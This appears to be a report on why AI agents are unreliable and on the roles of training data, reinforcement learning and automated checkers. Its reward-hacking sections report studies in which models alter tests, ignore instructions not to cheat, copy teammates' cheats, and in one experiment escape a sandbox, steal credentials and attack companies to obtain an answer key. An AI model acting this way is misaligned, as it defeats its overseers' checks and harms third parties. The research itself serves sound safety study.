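Examples can mislead a model even if every one is correct and relevant. For example, someone might keep a diary of what they had for dinner each day and whether they enjoyed it. They always order pizza, tacos or soup according to what they crave that day, so every entry ends with "enjoyed", but the diary doesn't record the craving.

Now a model trained on the diary chooses the dinner. Its input doesn't include today's craving, so it gives each dish a probability of one third and happens to sample tacos. In the diary, "tacos" was always followed by "enjoyed", so once the word is in the context, the model predicts with near certainty that the person will enjoy the meal, although the true chance is one in three.

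Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion: the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. In general, let θ be the hidden cause and a the action. Someone who watches the expert act should update their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

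This is right for the expert's actions, because the expert knew θ. The model picked its action without knowing θ, so the action carries no information about it. The correct belief after the model's own action is the belief from before:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action that didn't arise from its usual causes. With this rule, the predicted chance that the person enjoys the tacos is one third. If they dislike the meal, the agent can rule out tacos and try pizza or soup the next time they have the same craving. A model that simply continues the diary has no "tacos, not enjoyed" entry to learn from.

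A support agent could make the same mistake, although this example is inferred from the theory. Staff usually check the payment system before refunding a duplicate charge, but the transcript may not show the check. A model that imitates the transcript could therefore announce a refund without checking. The announcement would then lead the model to assign a higher probability, in its later predictions, to the customer really having been charged twice.

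The problem goes away if the context contains the hidden cause, or enough information to identify it. For the support agent, that means including the payment lookup in the training transcripts and giving the agent access to the same lookup. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions if the training signal is counterfactual, meaning it reflects what the expert would have done in the model's place. DAgger collects such labels. Ortega and colleagues' main example is a toy problem, so it illustrates how self-delusion arises but can't be used to estimate how often it affects today's agents.

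### Facts that appear only once

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proves that even a model pretrained on error-free text should be expected to make errors like these.

The proof compares writing with answering a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Take a test set that is half true statements from the training distribution and half random false ones. Use the language model as a classifier by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If err_IIV is the share of the test set that this classifier gets wrong, the rate at which the model writes false statements satisfies:

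err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, the term |V| / |E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, that is, how far the total probability it gives to accepted statements differs from their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a simple rescaling of the probabilities would otherwise improve the model's predictions. So if the classifier misjudges 10% of the test set, the model will write false statements nearly 20% of the time.

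Every mistake by the classifier corresponds to false text from the model. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are false.

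For arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this bound by only about one percentage point, plus δ.

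Alan Turing devised an estimate in which the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Many facts seen only once in the training data therefore indicate that many others are missing from it. The facts seen once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

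The proof assumes that every training example is true, so this result is about gaps in the data. An earlier version of the framework defined a fact as any statement that the source documents could contain, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, so it had no separate notion of truth. Kalai and colleagues expect false training data to raise the error rate further, but they don't calculate by how much.

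Their second claim limits how much the data can explain. The bound applies to calibrated models, and a developer can give up calibration. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, however small the database. According to Kalai and colleagues, models keep guessing after further training because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this right-or-wrong scoring, including SWE-bench, in which models write patches for real software.

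"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and basing the penalty for wrong answers on that threshold. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer at confidence threshold t loses t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average. Two developers who use the same data but different penalties could therefore produce models that guess at very different rates.

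Some errors have causes other than training data. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that R1 is the better model for this task.

All of these results concern statements. Extending them to actions is an inference, but it seems reasonable for the arguments of tool calls, because these can also be arbitrary facts, such as a customer's account number or the name of a rarely used software setting. An agent that lacks such a fact can invent it, look it up or ask. If training gives credit only for finished tasks and counts a run that ends in a question as a failure, inventing an account number has a higher expected score than asking for it.

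### Coverage

Training data doesn't have to be mostly correct if the developer can generate many answers and pick out a good one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse this method, called best-of-N, in which a model produces N responses and a scorer keeps the best. They define a coverage profile:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the trained model. The profile is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times less probable than the data does, so lower is better. Suppose a correct response appears 10% of the time in the data, but the model gives it a probability of 0.01%. The ratio is 1,000, and a developer who draws 100 responses from the model has a 1% chance of seeing it.

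Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. They also prove that training a model to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than average prediction error as training data increases. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the model's average prediction error kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of best-of-N success.

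The theory assumes that the training data covers the task. If only 10% of the responses in the data are correct, best-of-N can still work well, provided that the scorer recognises a correct response. If the data contains no correct responses, the theory gives no reason to expect the model to produce one. Best-of-N therefore works much better with unreliable data than with irrelevant data. An agent that acts once, with no scorer, doesn't get this benefit. If it perfectly copied data in which 10% of responses were correct, it would be right 10% of the time.

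Good coverage can also hide rare gaps. Chen and colleagues give the example of an outcome so rare that it never appears in the training set, so the model gives it a probability of zero. This barely changes the coverage profile or average success, because the outcome is such a small part of the data. But the rare case may be the one where a mistake does the most damage.

### Outside the training distribution

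The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that training data limits what a neural network can do, but he doubts that more data will fix the problem. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he repeats an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it. An agent that passes its tests may therefore fail without warning on a slightly different task.

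Marcus's evidence is a paper by Apple researchers that tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A Claude model solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the research, told Marcus that giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help. Marcus concludes that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms, and he favours systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

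Marcus himself discusses the objection that many people also fail at eight discs. He replies that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably. That is a fair answer for anyone who wants a dependable agent.

A better objection is that his argument doesn't specify where the training distribution ends. Marcus points out that code for solving the puzzle is freely available on the web, so the models had probably seen the method many times. It is then unclear why six discs would be inside the distribution and eight outside it. If we can tell that a task is outside only because the model fails at it, the argument can't predict failures. The boundary also moves as models change. Marcus's evidence comes from 2025 models, and one reader commented under his post that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight discs.

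Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, show how to draw such a boundary before testing. In their simplest task, the input is three symbols. A hidden rule combines the first two into an intermediate symbol, and another rule combines that with the third to give the answer. If two opening pairs always lead to the same answer in the training examples when the third symbol is the same, a learner can treat the pairs as interchangeable. Chang and colleagues use the term "coverage" differently from Chen. They define it as all the inputs a learner can reach from the training examples through such swaps.

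They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a version with 50 symbols. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 2%, however long the models trained. The models learned covered cases faster and better when more examples supported the swap, so a rare combination can be hard for a model even when the data technically covers it.

This supports Marcus for models that rely on matching patterns alone. But Chang and colleagues deliberately made the rules random, so the models had no other regularity to learn. Real tasks usually have regularities, such as the rules of arithmetic or a procedure that works for any number of discs. Later work also treats the boundary as gradual. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses a continuous measure that runs from evenly sampled training data to data in which some parts never appear in certain positions. *Type Diversity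 Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) attributes success on new combinations to variety in the training data. If that holds for large models too, better-chosen data can push the boundary outwards, which the data view predicts and Marcus doubts. Experiments on choosing examples for agents provide more direct evidence on this than the puzzles do.

### A legal standard for data

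Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" and complete for the intended purpose. Most customer-service agents would not count as high-risk.

This standard will be difficult to apply to agents. A set of expert transcripts could look representative of the job and still leave out the situations that an agent creates through its own mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' bound also means that error-free data doesn't guarantee an error-free model, so a regulator can't infer an agent's reliability from its dataset alone.

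An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, giving developers more time to prepare (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

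## The view that learning from results will make agents reliable

An agent that learns only from examples inherits their mistakes and gaps. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that an agent trained to imitate people can't go far beyond them, and that good human data is running out. They want agents to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's heart rate and sleep. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, as an early success. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

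Practice of this kind would address two of the problems with imitation. A support agent that trains on simulated customers learns from the situations its own mistakes create, as in DAgger, but without an expert to label every step. It also learns from the results of its choices, including bad results like the "tacos, not enjoyed" entries that were missing from the dinner diary.

AI companies already train agents in simulated work environments, which combine tasks and tools with a program that scores the result. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. The company hypothesizes that updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training caused the improvement. But it admitted that its audits before release hadn't revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did.

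### How a reward shifts probability

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the result for attempt i, called its advantage, as:

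Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of an attempt's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

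If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. This makes rare faults hard to train away. If an agent issues an unwarranted refund once in 3,000 runs, only about one group in 375 will contain such a refund, and the model can't learn to avoid it from the other groups.

Developers often add a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point. Training then maximises:

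average reward − β · D(π‖π₀)

π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, D measures how far they differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another no longer raises the total. This means that r(a) − β · ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) has the same value for every action a, and solving for π gives:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For an action of one token at temperature 1, the formula amounts to adding r/β to the token's score. Softmax has no term for correctness, but a reward that measures correctness can add one.

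Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 and every alternative earns 0. With β = 0.2, the odds of the right action rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 22,000.

| Starting probability of the right action | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |

Earlier data still matters because it sets the starting probability. After training with the same rewards and the same β = 0.2, one agent could choose the right action 60% of the time and another almost never.

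Many published experiments use a much weaker penalty than this, or none. Under the formula, almost any rewarded action can then approach a probability of 100%, but the model has to try an action before that action can be rewarded. With eight attempts per group, an action that starts at 1% appears in about one group in 13, and one that starts at 0.01% appears in about one group in 1,250.

### New abilities or more frequent old ones

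If a model can learn only from attempts it already makes, reinforcement learning may only make it succeed more often at problems it can already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k in the hundreds, this approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

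The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

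A model with 128 attempts might also reach some correct answers by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

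Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' solutions were already within the original models' range. As further evidence, an original model gave high probabilities to its trained version's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. Reduced randomness explains part of the narrower range. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, it solved somewhat more problems, but still fewer than the original.

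By contrast, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, improved its performance at every number of attempts. This supports the data view, since the new abilities came from the stronger model's examples.

Training an agent to succeed more often at tasks it can already sometimes do still makes it more reliable. A company that runs its support agent once per customer doesn't benefit if the agent would have succeeded on the 200th attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time on each of ten tasks, and after training it always succeeds on five and always fails on the other five. Its average chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from almost 100% to 50%. But its average chance of succeeding on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 40% to 50%, and its average chance of succeeding on five attempts in a row (pass^5) rises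 from 1% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues saw a milder shift of this kind on Minerva. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more that it never solved. This left fewer problems that it solved in some runs and failed in others.

The problems in that study required no interaction with an environment, and Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction might lead to a different result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of texts. They trained it on 200 questions and then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. Some questions required a chain of searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality.

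Of 100 such questions, the untrained agent solved 77 at least once, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A third agent, fine-tuned on expert trajectories for the same 200 training questions, solved 73. On mathematics problems without the search tool, reinforcement learning did not change the number solved at least once.

The gain over the untrained agent comes from five newly solved questions and one lost. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The advantage over the fine-tuned agent is more convincing, because nine questions were solved only by reinforcement learning and one only by fine-tuning. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But on a single attempt, the agent trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as the untrained one. The experiment is therefore better evidence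 that reinforcement learning widens an agent's range of abilities than that it makes the agent more reliable.

Cai and colleagues accept that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly stays within the original model's range, so they widen that range first. They gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the weaker model learned from them before reinforcement learning began. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

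This result suggests that a few well-placed examples can make reinforcement learning much more effective. However, some of the gain may have come from the choice of problems for reinforcement learning, which Cai and colleagues also selected by difficulty.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original limits. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes those limits as "largely unbreached", though it also covers methods meant to overcome them. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended a model's range.

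Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Zhai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly favoured strategies the original agent already had, especially those that made better use of the search results. On a long task, this can be enough for an agent to start succeeding where it almost always failed before. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the original agent gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole task in 0.1% of runs, so a tester who runs it 64 times has a 94% chance of seeing no successes. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the agent completes the task 60% of the time. To its user this is a new ability, even though the agent could already do each step some of the time.

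The experiments of Yue, Zhai and Cai used fairly small models, so they don't show what far larger training runs can achieve. AI companies' agents now complete much longer tasks, but their measured reliability has risen more slowly. These trends can't settle the dispute either, because companies change the models, data and rewards at the same time.

### Rewards for the wrong action

Learning from results also requires measuring them correctly. Suppose a company rewards its support agent when customers say they are satisfied. Customers like refunds, so an unwarranted refund earns a reward of 1, while looking up the order or asking a question earns 0. In the first example of this report, the refund had a probability of 1.6%. With β = 0.2, training would raise that probability to about 71%.

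A faulty reward can therefore do more damage than a similar fault in the examples. An agent that imitates examples repeats a mistake only about as often as it appears in them, but if the reward is higher for the mistake, training can turn a rare action into the agent's usual choice. The examples may also have been a better guide than the reward. In this case, an agent that had only imitated staff would seldom have issued the refund.

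Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Hard tasks are especially vulnerable. Suppose a model writes a working program in 0.01% of attempts, but changes the tests so that they pass in 1% of attempts. If the scoring program rewards both equally, training with β = 0.2 raises the probability of the working program to 0.6% and that of the cheat to 60%. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the same flaw would do little harm.

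Earlier training data can affect how likely a model is to cheat. In preliminary experiments for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed but did not demonstrate Claude's tendency to cheat. The models cheated more or less often depending on the documents.

Anthropic examined the wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, according to a summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they repeated the study with four open models, leaving three known ways to cheat in the coding tasks.

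In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most training runs, because the reward for cheating outweighed the instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes similar behaviour in current agents, which sometimes cheat while referring to the instruction not to.

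In another version, the prompt didn't mention the cheats, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had trained further before release, did not.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent than in Anthropic's study. One Olmo model misbehaved 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but its overall misalignment score was 12.8%. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. The comparison model for this Olmo run also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may explain only part of the change. When they combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

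Anthropic's researchers later ran a larger version of this experiment. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026), they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments they knew were open to cheating. They wanted to see what might happen if a company did little to prevent cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

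One of the simulations was based on the Hugging Face incident. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for such incidents. Qi and colleagues tentatively consider reward hacking during training a plausible contributor, which is compatible with LeCun's explanation.

The trained model appeared aligned in tests where it had no clear grader to satisfy. The fault is hard to find because an agent can behave well in ordinary tests and badly when it detects a way to score. In a related finding, OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that several leading models explicitly reasoned during training about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

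Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models improve. They recommend searching environments for exploitable flaws before training and monitoring models during training. People still have to decide what counts as a good result and check that the reward measures it, so dependence on human examples falls less than Silver and Sutton hoped.

### How often current agents cheat

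In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models for reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

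The table combines Gray Swan's own figures for four models with four more from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
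| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Like an average success rate, an average of 0.8% can hide large differences between tasks. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. Tests can also miss some cheating. UK AISI, the institute where Golechha and colleagues work, uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates as lower bounds.

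Gray Swan's test measures behaviour but doesn't show what in training caused it. A low rate could come from sound rewards, good examples or later training against cheating. It could also mean the model is capable enough to finish the tasks without a shortcut.

An agent's context also affects how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

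These differences arose without further training, so a cheating rate from one test may not hold in another setting. To measure how much a faulty reward contributes to cheating, researchers have to train the same model with and without the fault and test both versions in the same contexts, as Golechha and colleagues did.

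## The view that random choice is harmless if results are checked

A program that scores an agent's attempts during training can also check its work in use. If the system releases only work that passes, variation between runs may not matter. Steven Sklar, a software developer, used to object to programming with language models because the same prompt can produce different code each time. He explains why he changed his mind in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), a post on his blog sklar.rocks. He argues that the result has to be exact but there are endless correct ways to reach it, and that developers have always built working applications with very different languages and tools.

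The company Harmonic takes a similar position. Wired's January 2026 article on the Sikkas' theorem also covers Harmonic's system Aristotle, which translates a model's output into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Tudor Achim, a co-founder of Harmonic, doesn't think making agents reliable is as big a problem as some critics believe. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that when models write proofs, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

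This doesn't refute the Sikkas' argument, since a model that can't solve a problem will still fail. But a good checker will reject its wrong answer, so the user gets no answer instead.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, the attempts are independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is:

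P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a perfect checker, a company needs an agent to succeed only once per customer, rather than on every run. An agent that is right 30% of the time succeeds at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, a probability known as pass@k (here, k = 10). In the other 3% of cases, it returns nothing and the company can pass the task to a person.

Random choice is useful when results are checked because it makes repeated attempts differ. With greedy choice, ten attempts at the same prompt would give nearly identical answers, and if the first was wrong, the checker would probably reject all ten. Retrying also does little for an agent that fails the same tasks every time. If an agent always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the rest, ten attempts per task leave its success rate at 30%. The harness can help by adding the checker's error message to the context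 before the next attempt.

Most checkers make mistakes. Let f be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and assume that it accepts every right one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then:

P(wrong | accepted) = f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

With p = 30% and f = 5%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.035 / 0.335, or about one in ten. With the same checker, this share is much lower on easy tasks and much higher on hard ones.

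| Chance that an attempt is right | Attempts for a 97% chance of success, perfect checker | Accepted answers that are wrong, f = 5% | Accepted answers that are wrong, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 10 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 349 | 83% | 9% |

More attempts don't improve these shares, and they can increase the number of wrong answers that reach users. At p = 30% and f = 5%, a single attempt delivers a wrong answer 3.5% of the time, because the checker usually rejects the attempt and the user gets nothing. If the agent makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the checker accepts one, it delivers a wrong answer about 10% of the time.

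The formula also treats f as a fixed property of the checker, but f also depends on which mistakes the agent makes. Suppose the agent is right in 30% of attempts, makes one particular mistake in 50%, and makes other mistakes in the remaining 20%. If the checker catches all the other mistakes but always misses that one, five in eight accepted answers are wrong. Training the agent against the same checker can make the undetected mistake more common, which is a form of reward hacking.

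Sklar also relies on having agents write software tools for other agents to use. For example, an agent could write a program that calculates refunds, and a developer could test it thoroughly once. The program would give the same output for the same input, whereas an agent that worked out each refund itself could make an error each time. The agent using the program still chooses when to call it and with which arguments, so those choices can vary.

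### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A proof checker comes closest to the perfect checker in the formula. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company's partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for instance to compress files.

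The project started from existing fuzz harnesses in Google's OSS-Fuzz. These short test programs feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. A test can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turned these tests into theorems. The project compiled each library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, adding checks that turn many hidden memory errors into visible crashes. Software then generated the theorem that this program never crashes. Claude wrote a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's small core, the kernel, checked it.

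If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and then had to prove the theorem for the patched version. An agent could cheat by rewriting the program to do nothing, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses across the 123 libraries. Each proof shows that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without making a memory-safety error or failing an assertion (a condition the programmers required to be true). This holds for every response from the operating system and every memory layout that the model of the computer allows. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, such as whether compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and the proofs cover those properties too.

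A typical proof is about 600,000 lines of Rocq. Another run of Claude might produce a completely different proof, and either would be acceptable. People need to trust the theorem, the model of the computer and the proof checker, but they don't need to read the proofs.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, although they proved that it met a much fuller description of what it should do. Claude also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

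The proofs apply to single-threaded programs with all their code in one file and a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes. They are also limited to RISC-V processors, though this may be temporary. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a much more widely used type of processor.

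More seriously, each proof covers only the way its harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its harness opens whatever input it receives, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. A proof can show that this never crashes for any input under 64 megabytes. But if a program opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes and then asks for another 40, it gets 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. Reading twice is normal use, so the library has a bug even though the proof is correct.

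Lim and colleagues then examined 29 of the verified libraries and found that a library's harness included, on average, 22.1% of its functions. They used AI agents to build broader harnesses that cover 89.3% on average and can call functions in any legal order. Testing with these harnesses revealed new bugs. Proving that the broader harnesses never fail will be harder, because a proof has to cover call sequences of any length. The team has published the harnesses as a challenge for others.

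Mathematics suits this method well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A proof checker's false-acceptance rate is tiny but not zero, because the software around its kernel can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a very short, nonsensical proof of the same theorem that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in how it cuts up text. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

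### Work that a test can't fully judge

Harmonic's method doesn't extend to work like history essays, as the Wired article notes, because no proof can establish that an essay is good. Even software has this problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. For example, an online shop might apply a discount twice. The program doesn't crash, so automated tools rarely detect the bug.

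Achim told Wired that most models can already reason well enough to book a travel itinerary. Ordinary software could check that the flights connect and the total is within budget, but not whether the traveller would have paid £30 more to avoid a 5 a.m. departure, unless someone had written that preference down. A developer can ask a second model to judge such things, but without people who know the right answer, it is hard to measure how often that model accepts a bad choice. If both models learned from similar data, the second may miss the first one's mistakes.

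For other tasks, the tests check only part of the aim. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could fix six serious security flaws. In some versions of the experiment, the models could use a validator to improve their patches. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program does. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but a developer who relied on the tests alone would have accepted some of these patches.

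A proof has the same weakness if the theorem leaves something out. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call this an excellent way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the chosen model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this point, but the library that fails on a second read supports it.

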